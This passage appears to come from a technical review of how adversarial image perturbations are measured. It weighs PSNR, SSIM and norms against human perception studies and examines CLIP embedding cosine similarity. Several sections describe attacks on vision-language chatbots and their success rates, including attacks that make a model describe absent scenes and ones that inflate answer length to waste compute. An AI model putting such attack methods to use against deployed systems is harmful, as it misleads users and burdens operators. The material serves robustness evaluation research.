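Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected far more data. They applied twelve kinds of attack to 400 photographs, kept the 10,586 altered images that fooled the network, and had 60 observers rate them in a laboratory, with 15 observers rating each image. The attacks included ordinary noise, changes to a few scattered pixels, and square blocks. This variety makes the ratings a better test than the 2019 experiment, which used six noise attacks. The ratings are the best evidence so far on how well PSNR, SSIM and the norms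 match what people see in noise-like attacks.

PSNR and L2 have the same rank correlation, 0.885, because every image in the collection is 512 by 512 pixels, and at a fixed size the two measures always rank images in opposite orders. The L2 entry in the table is therefore not independent evidence for PSNR. The linear correlations differ, at 0.879 for PSNR and 0.741 for L2, because the opinion scores follow the logarithm of the norm more closely than the norm itself.

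The rating method probably favours PSNR somewhat. Observers first had five seconds to spot a difference. If they saw one, they rated how annoying it was, which gave a score below 0.8. If not, they opened a greyscale map of the differences and amplified it, from 5 up to 20 times, until the change appeared. The more amplification it took, the higher the score, up to 1. Scores above 0.8 therefore reflect the size of the brightness differences, which is close to what PSNR measures, rather than what anyone can see in the picture. The researchers reasonably wanted to distinguish between invisible changes, which the usual five-step scale puts in a single category, but an image scoring 0.95 isn't necessarily harder to tell from the original than one scoring 0.85.

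Their treatment of outliers is also unusual. As they describe it, they discard any score more than about half a standard deviation from the image's average, which would remove about 60% of the scores if they follow a bell curve. The averages probably don't shift much, but they rest on fewer opinions than the reported 15 per image.

The L-infinity norm does worst of the four measures in all three studies. Its correlation with the ratings comes mainly from differences in attack strength. Among the twelve noise attacks in *Hide and Seek*, its correlation with detection was about 0.05 in a version of the test without the original image. Six of these attacks shared a budget of 8 levels and had almost the same L-infinity norm, so the norm can't explain why people noticed some of those six more than others. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool had larger L-infinity norms than those six but changed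 the pictures less overall.

### Taking the clean image away

People who come across an adversarial image in practice rarely have the original. *Hide and Seek* tested this with about 500 responses in each of three conditions:

| Available for comparison | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correlation, PSNR | Correlation, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
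| Three other clean images from the same collection | 62.2% | 12.5% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The paper takes the rise from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against the idea that attacks are more likely to go unnoticed by people who don't know the data. But people with nothing to compare against also flagged almost twice as many clean images. The difference between the flagging rates for altered and clean images falls from 71 percentage points to 50 and then to 44, so people with nothing to compare against were more suspicious but no better at telling altered images from clean ones.

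The two correlations fall sharply when viewers cannot see the original, and SSIM's small disadvantage disappears. Most of the fall seems to come from attacks that change the style of the whole picture. One of these, which applies an Instagram filter, has an average PSNR of 12.6 dB, the worst of all the attacks, and people noticed it in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons. Without the original, they flagged it only 33 to 39% of the time, because a filtered photograph looks like an ordinary photograph. Any full-reference metric will have trouble with such an image because it measures the distance from a picture the viewer has never seen.

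Having the original image for comparison matters much less when the attack adds noise. Across the twelve noise attacks, PSNR still correlated with detection at 0.80 when people had other images from the collection and at 0.75 when they had no images to compare. The correlations for SSIM were 0.77 and 0.70. People can notice grain without seeing a clean copy, especially on a plain background.

### Recoloured and redrawn pictures

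*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studied "unrestricted" attacks, which are designed to keep the picture natural without limiting the size of the pixel changes. Three of the six attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each participant saw 50 real and 50 altered photographs one at a time, without a reference image for comparison, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers tested for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, and ended up with 346 usable participants of the 599 invited.

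The study also used a better statistical test than most earlier work. An ordinary test looks for a difference between real and altered images, but a small or noisy study can easily miss a difference that exists, so failing to find one doesn't prove that an attack is imperceptible. An equivalence test requires evidence that the two average ratings are close, here within 0.2 points. None of the six attacks passed this test, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible.

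| Attack | Type | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | TOPIQ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.359 | 17 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 0.458 | 21 |
| ACA | diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 0.278 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 0.299 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 0.346 | 31 |

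TOPIQ is a full-reference quality measure, and the combined score adds up each attack's rankings on eight automatic measures. Higher is better for both. Natural Color Fool has by far the best combined score, but people rated it worst. TOPIQ's ranking of the attacks has a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the human ranking, which is indistinguishable from chance with only six attacks.

The Fréchet distance, a popular measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. Part of this reversal may be an artefact of set size, because the distance tends to be too high for small sets and the attacks left sets of very different sizes. Natural Color Fool fooled the network on 92% of the photographs and AdvPP on 8%, so about 2,700 images represent the first attack and about 240 the second.

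Seven of the eight measures in the combined score compare whole sets of images, so the ranking provides little direct evidence about PSNR or SSIM. The Instagram filter example in *Hide and Seek* is better evidence that PSNR and SSIM also fail on this kind of change.

OpenAI's GPT-4o came closer to human judgment than any of these measures. Fazlija and colleagues asked it to rate the same kinds of image on the same scale, and its ranking of the attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking. However, it rated AdvPP's images as probably real (0.50), while people leaned towards "modified".

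### Why the studies disagree about SSIM

Using SSIM led Sharif and colleagues to more recognizable pictures. SSIM reached 0.939 in the 2019 ratings, but it failed outright in the threshold experiment and fell clearly behind PSNR in the 2025 ratings. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things.

The range of distortion explains much of the difference in results between the first rating study and the threshold experiment. Fezza and colleagues varied the strength of each attack over a very wide range, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Sen and colleagues compared only images at the threshold of visibility, which removed that variation. SSIM can fall steadily as each attack gets stronger and still have very different values for different attacks at the point where people first notice them. It would then do well in the first study and badly in the second.

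How well a measure matches human judgment also depends on the task. Naming an object depends on whether its shapes survive, and SSIM's structure term is sensitive to that. Spotting a faint change is a different skill, and rating how annoying a change is falls somewhere in between. SSIM's designers wanted to measure quality rather than visibility, so it isn't surprising that SSIM does worst in the experiment that tests only visibility.

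Sen and colleagues also gave every pixel in their 7 by 7 windows equal weight, so their scores differ from those of the original version of SSIM, which weights pixels unequally.

Differences in the types of distortion tested probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. On LIVE, a standard collection of ordinary distortions such as blur, Liu, Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.948 for SSIM and 0.873 for PSNR. On TID2013, which covers 24 types of distortion, the values are 0.727 and 0.687. PSNR has the higher correlation on the adversarial images, probably partly because that collection includes changes to small blocks and scattered pixels, which people notice at once but which barely affect SSIM's average over all windows. SSIM's reputation for matching human vision comes largely from tests on ordinary distortions, so it doesn't justify preferring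 SSIM to PSNR for adversarial noise.

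## Embedding cosine similarity

Unlike the norms, PSNR and SSIM, embedding cosine similarity depends on the choice of encoder, so its values for perturbations A to D can't be calculated from a formula alone. A researcher has to run the clean and perturbed images through a named encoder and compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

### Cosine and distance

For embeddings u and v with k numbers each,

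cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ) / (‖u‖₂ ‖v‖₂)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, u·v. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only the directions. CLIP and similar models scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product, and the squared distance between the embeddings is

‖u − v‖₂² = ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² − 2(u·v) = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that ranking unit-length embeddings by cosine similarity gives the same order as ranking them by Euclidean distance. Reporting both therefore adds no information.

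| Cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 14° | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.18 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |

A cosine similarity close to 1 can make two embeddings seem closer than they are, because the drop in cosine grows with the square of the distance between them. At a cosine of 0.97, the embedding has already moved by about a quarter of its length. Some papers report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so a reader should check which of the two a table contains.

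### Three comparisons with the same name

Researchers use cosine similarity to compare the perturbed image's embedding with that of the clean image, a target image, or a piece of text. Comparison with the clean image shows how far the embedding has moved, but not in which direction. Comparison with a target image shows whether the embedding has moved close to the one the attacker wanted, such as that of another person's face. Comparison with text shows how well the image matches a label or caption.

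A perturbed image's cosine similarity to the clean image only loosely constrains its cosine similarity to a target. Angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the perturbed image and the target must lie between the difference and the sum of the other two angles. Suppose the clean image and the target have a cosine of 0.3 (72.5°), and the perturbed image and the clean image have a cosine of 0.5 (60°). The perturbed image is then between 12.5° and 132.5° from the target, so their cosine can be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98.

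A high cosine with the clean image is more informative. If that cosine is 0.97, the perturbed image's cosine with the target in this example can be at most about 0.52.

Image-text cosines are also on a different scale from image-image cosines. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured CLIP embeddings of photographs and captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Pairs of images had an average cosine of about 0.3, and so did pairs of captions, but the average between images and captions was about 0. CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) explains that CLIP's training rewards matching the right caption to each image, without requiring the two to have the same embedding. A caption can therefore be the best available match for an image even if their cosine looks low.

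### How a cosine becomes a decision

CLIP chooses the label whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. As *ATAC* describes, the model gets probabilities by dividing each cosine by a temperature, typically 0.01, and applying the exponential function. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine 0.01 higher than a rival label's gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a cosine 0.05 higher gives about 148 to 1.

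An example with two labels shows that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images doesn't determine which label the perturbed image gets. Let the embeddings have three coordinates, with "dog" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, −0.6, 0). The labels differ only in the second coordinate, so an image is classified as a dog if its second coordinate is positive and as a cat if it is negative.

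| | Borderline image | Clear image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean embedding | (0.99995, 0.01, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Perturbed embedding | (0.99995, −0.01, 0) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |
| Cosine between them | 0.9998 | −0.28 |
| Lead of "dog" before | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| Lead of "dog" after | −0.012 | 0.72 |
| Answer | dog, then cat | dog both times |

The prediction for the borderline image changes from 77% dog to 77% cat, although its embedding barely moves. The clear image's embedding rotates by more than 90 degrees, but only because of a change in a coordinate that doesn't affect the score for either label.

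The same geometry gives the smallest movement that can change an answer. If the winning label leads by m, and the two label embeddings are a distance D apart, the answer cannot change while the cosine between the clean and perturbed images stays above √(1 − (m/D)²). For two labels with a cosine of 0.8 (D = 0.63) and a lead of 0.05, this limit is 0.997. CLIP would give the winning label a probability of over 99%, but a perturbation in the worst direction could change the answer while leaving a cosine of almost 0.997. With more than two labels, the cosine has to stay above the limit for every rival label.

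Attackers find such directions easily. *ATAC* attacked CLIP on 13 image datasets with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and CLIP's average accuracy fell from 62.6% to 0.1%.

Face verification compares the cosine similarity of two face embeddings with a fixed threshold. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) counts an impersonation as successful if the cosine between the altered face and the target face exceeds the face-recognition model's threshold. It sets the threshold at a false-accept rate of 0.01, so the model wrongly matches one in a hundred pairs of different people. If that threshold were 0.40, a rise in cosine from 0.39 to 0.41 would change the decision, but a rise from 0 to 0.35 would not. The success rate means little without the threshold, because a stricter threshold could only lower it.

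### Why 0.8 needs a scale

The face threshold has a clear meaning because it comes from the similarities of real pairs of faces. Similarly, interpreting a cosine of 0.8 between a clean and a perturbed photograph requires comparing it with the cosines that the same encoder gives for pairs of unrelated images.

Unrelated images can score well above 0 because real embeddings are not spread evenly across all directions. If they were, most scores would be close to 0. In 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP embeddings, about 95% of cosines between random directions fall below 0.07. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the average cosines inside transformers, the type of network behind most current encoders, are far higher than random directions would produce, and that this holds for several kinds of data.

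Published figures for CLIP differ widely. If the average is 0.3, as reported for MSCOCO images, 0.8 would indicate close similarity. But *Diversity and Diffusion*, which studies generated images, reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between CLIP image embeddings, so 0.8 would be ordinary there. The image collections and procedures differ, so neither figure is a general baseline for CLIP. Researchers have to measure the baseline using the encoder and images in their own experiment.

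The average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings depends on where the embeddings are centred. For a large set of unit-length embeddings, it equals the squared length of the mean embedding, so an average of 0.3 corresponds to a mean of length about 0.55. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) states more generally that the average approaches 1 when the mean lies far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is 0, whatever the shape of the embeddings' distribution.

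Subtracting the mean from both embeddings before computing the cosine removes this effect. In the MSCOCO test, it brought all the averages to about 0. If b is the average cosine of unrelated images, and both images are about as close to the mean as usual, the centred value is roughly

(cosine − b) / (1 − b)

| Average for unrelated images | A raw cosine of 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
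| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −1.00 |

The baseline varies between images even within one encoder and one collection. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) calls an image's average cosine with the others in the collection its conformity. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) finds that common images lie close to the mean and rare ones further away, so common images have higher conformity. A cosine of 0.6 after an attack could therefore be close to the baseline for an ordinary street scene but well above it for an unusual object. It makes sense to compute the baseline separately for each test image, which requires only its cosines with the rest of the collection.

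Rare images also cause problems in comparisons with text. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) proves that when embeddings form an elongated cluster, ranking images by their cosine with a label can disagree with ranking them by likelihood. The cosine uses only the component along the label's direction and ignores how the cluster spreads in other directions.

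Harmless edits also move an embedding, so the top of the scale needs measuring too. Perturbation A is a good control because it has the same norms as B but random signs. How much further B moves the embedding than A does is therefore a fair measure of the effect of B's chosen signs. Suppose that unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.30 in some encoder, and that the cosine with the original image is 0.96 after A and 0.45 after B. B has then moved the cosine (0.96 − 0.45) / (0.96 − 0.30), or 77%, of the way from the value for harmless noise to the value for an unrelated image. Light JPEG compression, a small crop and perturbation C would serve as further controls.

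*ATAC* describes CLIP's embeddings as fairly stable under flips, rotations and changes of colour, but finds that such harmless edits affect clean and attacked images differently. Flipping and rotating a clean image shifts its embedding in scattered directions, while the same edits shift an attacked image's embedding in a consistent direction, probably because they undo part of the attack. Moving the embedding along that direction raised average accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 80.9%. This exceeds CLIP's 62.6% on clean images, and the paper attributes much of the gain to a flaw in untargeted attacks that the defence can exploit. The baseline for harmless edits should therefore be measured on the clean image, and the cosine similarity on the exact file that the target model will receive.

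### Whether cosine means similarity

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection, showing that the cosines of learned embeddings can be arbitrary when training fixes only the dot products.

Their example is a type of model common in recommendation systems, which predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves the two items to (3, 1) and (3, −1), where their cosine similarity is 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. If the training objective doesn't favor one of these versions, the cosine similarity of the two items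 is arbitrary.

Bouhsine accepts this result but argues that it doesn't apply to embeddings constrained to unit length, because the rescaling would break the constraint. This seems right for models that train on cosines, as CLIP does. Normalizing afterwards is not enough, because the cosine formula already divides by the lengths, so the two items would still score 0.8.

The objection still partly applies to adversarial images. Researchers sometimes take features from inside a network, before any normalization, where training may not have determined the cosines. Even at CLIP's output, training compares images with captions rather than with other images, so the cosine between two images is a by-product, though evidently a useful one.

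### Whether the cosine tracks behaviour

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial images with lower cosine similarity to the clean image affect a chatbot more. The test used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. The paper's attack, SAGA, and two earlier ones try to make a chatbot describe a scene that is not in the picture. A language model scored how closely each description matched the attacker's text, and a score above 0.5 counted as success.

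| Attack | Mean cosine, clean against perturbed | Correlation of cosine distance with effect | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.508 | 0.041 | 36% |
| FOA-Attack | 0.504 | 0.055 | 35% |
| SAGA | 0.515 | 0.118 | 49% |

Only SAGA's correlation is distinguishable from zero, and it accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in effect. SAGA moved the embeddings slightly less than the other attacks but succeeded much more often.

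This is good evidence against using the cosine with the clean image to rank targeted attacks, but it doesn't show that the cosine is useless. The effect score measures closeness to the target text, while the cosine measures distance from the clean image, and the triangle inequality only loosely constrains one given the other. All the images were also heavily perturbed under the same budget. The correlation would probably be higher across a wider range, from harmless noise to strong attacks, for the same reason that a wide range of distortion raises the correlation between PSNR and human ratings.

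A separate test in the same paper measured any loss of accuracy, whether or not the chatbot described the target. Four chatbots answered 100 questions about pictures, and their average accuracy fell from 71.3% on clean images to between 44.3% and 47.3% under the three attacks. The attacks caused nearly equal drops in accuracy, and their mean cosines are also nearly equal. This weakly suggests that the cosine tracks general disruption better than targeted effects, since the test covered only three attacks and 100 questions.

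Attack success also depends on the target model. SAGA's images succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 12% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna. An image's cosine similarity in a given encoder is the same whichever model is attacked, so it cannot explain this difference.

*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, a high cosine with a large effect. It studies attacks that waste computing power by making a chatbot produce long answers. Its method, JPPO, lengthened the average answer of the model BLIP-2 from 8 words to 373 on MSCOCO photographs, while the CLIP cosine between the clean and altered images was 0.965. Across five models and two image collections, the cosine ranged from 0.952 to 0.988.

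JPPO also rewrites the user's prompt, so the image is not responsible for the whole effect. In a test on BLIP-2, optimizing the prompt alone gave 212 words and optimizing the image alone gave 83. An older attack in the same comparison, Verbose Images, changes only the picture and therefore makes a cleaner test. These are its results on MSCOCO, with the same budget of 8/255 for the attack and for random noise:

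| Model | CLIP cosine under attack | Words, clean image | Words, random noise | Words, Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.971 | 8 | 8 | 212 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.969 | 53 | 58 | 314 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.941 | 80 | 83 | 252 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.972 | 86 | 88 | 233 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.970 | 50 | 52 | 130 |

The cosine similarity is only weakly related to the size of the effect. BLIP-2's answers became 25 times as long at a cosine of 0.971, while Qwen2.5-VL's became three times as long at 0.941. On BLIP-2, another attack, Hidden Tail, gave a cosine of 0.958, lower than that of Verbose Images, but produced only 52 words.

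Ni and colleagues conclude that an attack can make a model much more expensive to run without moving the image's representation much. The attacks harmed the content of the answers as well as changing their length, so the cosine similarity between images can stay high even when the content of the answers suffers. When GPT-5.5 rated the answers for relevance from 1 to 5, clean images averaged 4.49 and Verbose Images 2.82 across all the models and both collections.

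Another explanation is that CLIP was the wrong encoder to measure. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use a different one, EVA-CLIP, according to *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025). A perturbation made for one of those models could change its own encoder's output a lot and leave CLIP's nearly unchanged. We can't tell from the reported cosines whether this happened, or whether the embedding barely changed in any encoder and the language part of the model was too sensitive to the small change.

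### Which encoder does the measuring

A perturbation may exploit quirks of the encoder that the attackers optimized it against, so a low cosine on that encoder is weak evidence about other models. Measuring the cosine on a held-out encoder removes most of this bias. Kwak and colleagues made their perturbations with three versions of CLIP and measured the cosine with a fourth, ViT-L/14. This is better than reusing one of the three, but all four have similar designs and training. An encoder trained on different data with a different method would be a harder test. If the cosine is 0.2 on the attacked encoder and 0.9 on an unrelated one, the perturbation is probably specific to the first, and readers need both numbers to see that.

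Ahmadieh and Karimian use held-out models throughout. They have four face-recognition models and test each one with altered faces that they made using only the other three. Average success was 84.9%, and it reached 95.0% on the model called MobileFace. Because each figure is a decision by a model that the attackers did not use, it is stronger evidence of a general effect than any cosine on the three surrogates would be. (The method has no connection with the DiffAttack in the SCOOTER ratings.)

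The attacked encoder is still the right choice for explaining why a particular chatbot failed, because a held-out encoder can miss a change that appears only in the embeddings from the chatbot's own encoder. The bias matters when the author presents the result as evidence about models in general.

### Comparing captions

Researchers can also compare the model's descriptions of the clean and perturbed images instead of the image embeddings. They either embed both descriptions with a sentence encoder and compute the cosine similarity, or ask a language model to judge how well the descriptions match. This measures the model's behaviour directly and works on commercial models whose encoders outsiders cannot inspect.

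Using a language model as the judge also introduces that model's biases. Kwak and colleagues had three language models judge the descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave of SAGA's images. The success rate was 49% with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, 36% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. SAGA outperformed the other attacks under every judge, so the comparison between attacks is much more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

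Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings can miss important changes in a caption. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tried a variant of their method that often made the chatbot LLaVA replace an object with a related one, such as a hen with a generic bird or a lionfish with a sea anemone. The cosine similarity between the clean and altered captions averaged 0.73, even though the altered caption is wrong for someone who needs to know whether the picture shows a lionfish.

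Text length can also distort the cosine. Many text encoders average the vectors of the words or word pieces in a passage. If each vector consists of a part common to all text and an individual part, averaging preserves the common part and shrinks the individual parts, so long passages look more alike. For example, if the individual part has nine times the squared norm of the common part, two unrelated 9-word passages have a cosine of about 0.5, and two unrelated 90-word passages have a cosine of about 0.91. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) finds a large effect of this kind in language models for code, a moderate one in the language model Mistral-7B and little in CLIP. Comparing an 8-word caption with a 212-word one needs particular care.

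Asking a specific question, such as whether the image contains a lionfish, avoids much of this trouble because the yes-or-no answer needs no sentence encoder. The answer covers only the object in the question, though.

### When part of the picture should stay the same

Someone protecting their privacy may want a model to overlook one object and describe everything else correctly. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs for this purpose. Before the change, the models always recognized the object in the marked region. Afterwards, they were asked whether it was there:

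| Model | Object still detected | Image cosine | Image cosine, rival method | Caption cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1.7% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.1% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

Here a higher cosine is better, up to a point. The researchers note that too high a value would mean the model can still see the object. With one variant, BLIP-2 could still detect the object in 65.4% of the pictures, and the caption cosine was 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the version in the table. The marked regions cover more than 60% of the image on average, so even a perfect result should change the embedding a lot.

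The method preserves more than its rival, but the claim that the rest of the picture keeps its meaning is harder to support. InstructBLIP's image cosine of 0.28 is close to the average for unrelated MSCOCO images in CLIP. However, InstructBLIP uses EVA-CLIP, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, and without an EVA-CLIP baseline it is unclear whether 0.28 reflects a preserved background or almost no preserved content. The image cosine was also measured with each model's own encoder, which the perturbation was designed to disturb.

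A copy of each photograph with the object's region painted over would be a suitable reference. Its cosine similarity to the clean image shows how much the embedding should change when the object disappears but the background stays. A perturbed image that scores well below this value has probably lost some of the background too, and one that scores well above it may still reveal the object. Asking the model about the background would test whether its answers still reflect it.

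## Why no single measure answers both questions

No single measure, however well designed, can show both how visible a perturbation is and how far it moves a model's representation, because the two depend on different things.

### The argument

Visibility depends on the picture, the viewing conditions and the person looking. It doesn't depend on the encoder, so switching to a new version of CLIP doesn't change how visible a given perturbation is.

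The shift in an embedding depends on the image and the encoder, not on the observer. With fixed settings, a pair of files has one PSNR and one SSIM, but a separate cosine similarity for each encoder. A measure that uses only the two files therefore can't determine the shift, however well it matches human judgment.

Even with the same picture, observer and encoder, two equally visible perturbations can move the embedding by very different amounts, and two that move it equally far can differ greatly in visibility.

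Suppose that a score rose whenever a perturbation became more visible, stayed the same whenever visibility did, and tracked the embedding shift in the same way. Two equally visible perturbations would then have the same score, and so the same shift. Since some equally visible perturbations have very different shifts, no such score exists. (Strictly speaking, one number can store two values if their digits alternate, so that 0.12 and 0.98 become 0.1928. But that is just two measures in one column, and ranking images by it would be meaningless.)

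Visibility and shift usually both increase as one attack gets stronger on one picture, but this relationship is not reliable across different kinds of perturbation.

### Size and direction

For a small perturbation, an encoder f is close to linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

J, the encoder's Jacobian at the clean image, has one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one embedding number changes with one pixel value. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) writes the perturbation as ηu, where η is its size and u its direction. Doubling η doubles the embedding shift, but changing u alone can reduce the shift from its maximum to almost zero.

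An example with two pixel values and a two-number embedding shows this. The clean embedding is (1, 0), and a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) of the pixel values adds 0.1(δ₁ + δ₂) to its first number and 10(δ₁ − δ₂) to its second.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | New embedding | Cosine with the clean one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.042 | (1.006, 0) | 1.00 |
| (0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.042 | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 |
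| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.42 | (1.06, 0) | 1.00 |

The first two perturbations have the same norms and PSNR, but only the second changes the embedding's direction. The last one is ten times as large, a change of about 77 levels, but the cosine stays at 1 because the perturbation only lengthens the embedding.

Real images allow far more such differences. If an encoder turns the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image into 512 numbers, then to a linear approximation, at least 150,016 independent directions of change have no effect on the embedding. An attacker looks for the few directions that change it.

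That explains how perturbations A and B can differ so much even though they share both norms and PSNR and can have nearly the same SSIM. Because A's signs are random, its squared shift averages ‖δ‖₂² times the sum of J's squared entries, divided by n. A perturbation with the same L2 norm can cause a squared shift of at most ‖δ‖₂²σ², where σ is J's largest singular value, the most that J can stretch any direction. The sum of J's squared entries lies between σ² and 512σ². With n = 150,528, the direction that J stretches most therefore moves the embedding between 17 (√(n/512)) and 388 (√n) times as far as A typically does.

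B can't quite reach this maximum, because all its changes must have the same size. If the entries of the best direction follow a bell curve, B keeps about 80% of the effect, which is still at least 14 times A's typical shift. The cosine registers only the part of the shift at right angles to the clean embedding, and 8 levels may be too large a step for the linear approximation, so these factors are rough guides. (Anyone building B should start from a slightly altered copy of the image. At the clean image the cosine is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow.)

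A similar factor applies to class labels. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that when the boundaries between classes are nearly flat, changing the label with random noise takes a perturbation about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial one. For ImageNet pictures, the factor is about 400. They also showed that the factor falls to √(n/m) when the attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times the minimum. On four networks, the average measured sizes were within 10% of this prediction.

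*JIVE* (2026) reports the same effect in image generators, where random changes to the input barely alter the picture because most of their energy goes into directions that the Jacobian shrinks. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) bases an attack on the directions that the Jacobian of a network's hidden layer stretches most. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to attack. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) warns that the computation needed to detect such weaknesses with random perturbations may grow exponentially with the number of input values.

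### Random noise and attacks on CLIP

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made the closest published comparison to A against B in *Beyond False Stability*. They attacked a version of CLIP with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and also added uniform random noise to clean images. Images with weak noise kept a high cosine similarity to the clean embeddings, while attacked images had the lowest similarity of all the conditions.

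The budgets match at 4/255, but the L2 norms don't quite. Uniform noise of up to 4 levels has a typical size of 2.3 levels, whereas an attack can use all 4 on every value. This can't explain the result, as CLIP's accuracy on eight datasets shows:

| Images | Largest possible change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 76.1% |
| Clean with strong noise | 48 levels | about 65% |
| Attacked | 4 levels | 0.01% |
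| Attacked, then strong noise | 52 levels | 60.5% |

(The second accuracy follows from the averages that Malik and colleagues report.) The strong noise alone gives a PSNR of about 19 dB and is easy to see. The attack has a PSNR of at least 36 dB but removes almost all of the model's accuracy. Adding strong noise to the attacked images makes them look much worse but moves their embeddings back towards the clean ones, so the damage to an image can become more visible while its embedding shift shrinks.

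Because the Jacobian depends on the image, the same noise can also affect two nearly identical pictures differently. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that weak random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images. They therefore treat a shift of less than 20% of the embedding's length as a possible sign of an attack. A 20% shift corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98 if the length stays the same. Malik and colleagues found that stronger noise has the opposite effect, moving the embeddings of attacked images further than those of clean ones.

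None of these experiments measured visibility, and equal norms don't guarantee equal visibility. The direct evidence comes from Sen and colleagues, who found that an attack moved a classifier's representation more than seven times as far as an equally visible set of red dots did. A good further test would compare B with its mirror image by adding each to the same photograph. Mirroring preserves the texture of the grain, so people would probably find the two about equally visible, but most of the signs would no longer match the encoder's Jacobian.

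### Learned perceptual metrics

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares images inside a network, as embedding cosine similarity does, but its designers tuned it to match human judgments. It may therefore seem to answer both questions.

As Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe it in *R-LPIPS*, both images go through a trained classifier, usually AlexNet, and LPIPS compares the network's responses at several layers:

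d(x, x′) = Σⱼ meanₚ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oⱼₚ(x) − oⱼₚ(x′))‖₂²

Here oⱼₚ is the list of responses in layer j at position p, wⱼ is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The formula averages the weighted squared differences over all positions in each layer, then adds the layer averages. Identical images score 0. The weights are learned from BAPPS, a dataset in which people saw a small reference picture with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. Training adjusts the weights until the distances predict those choices.

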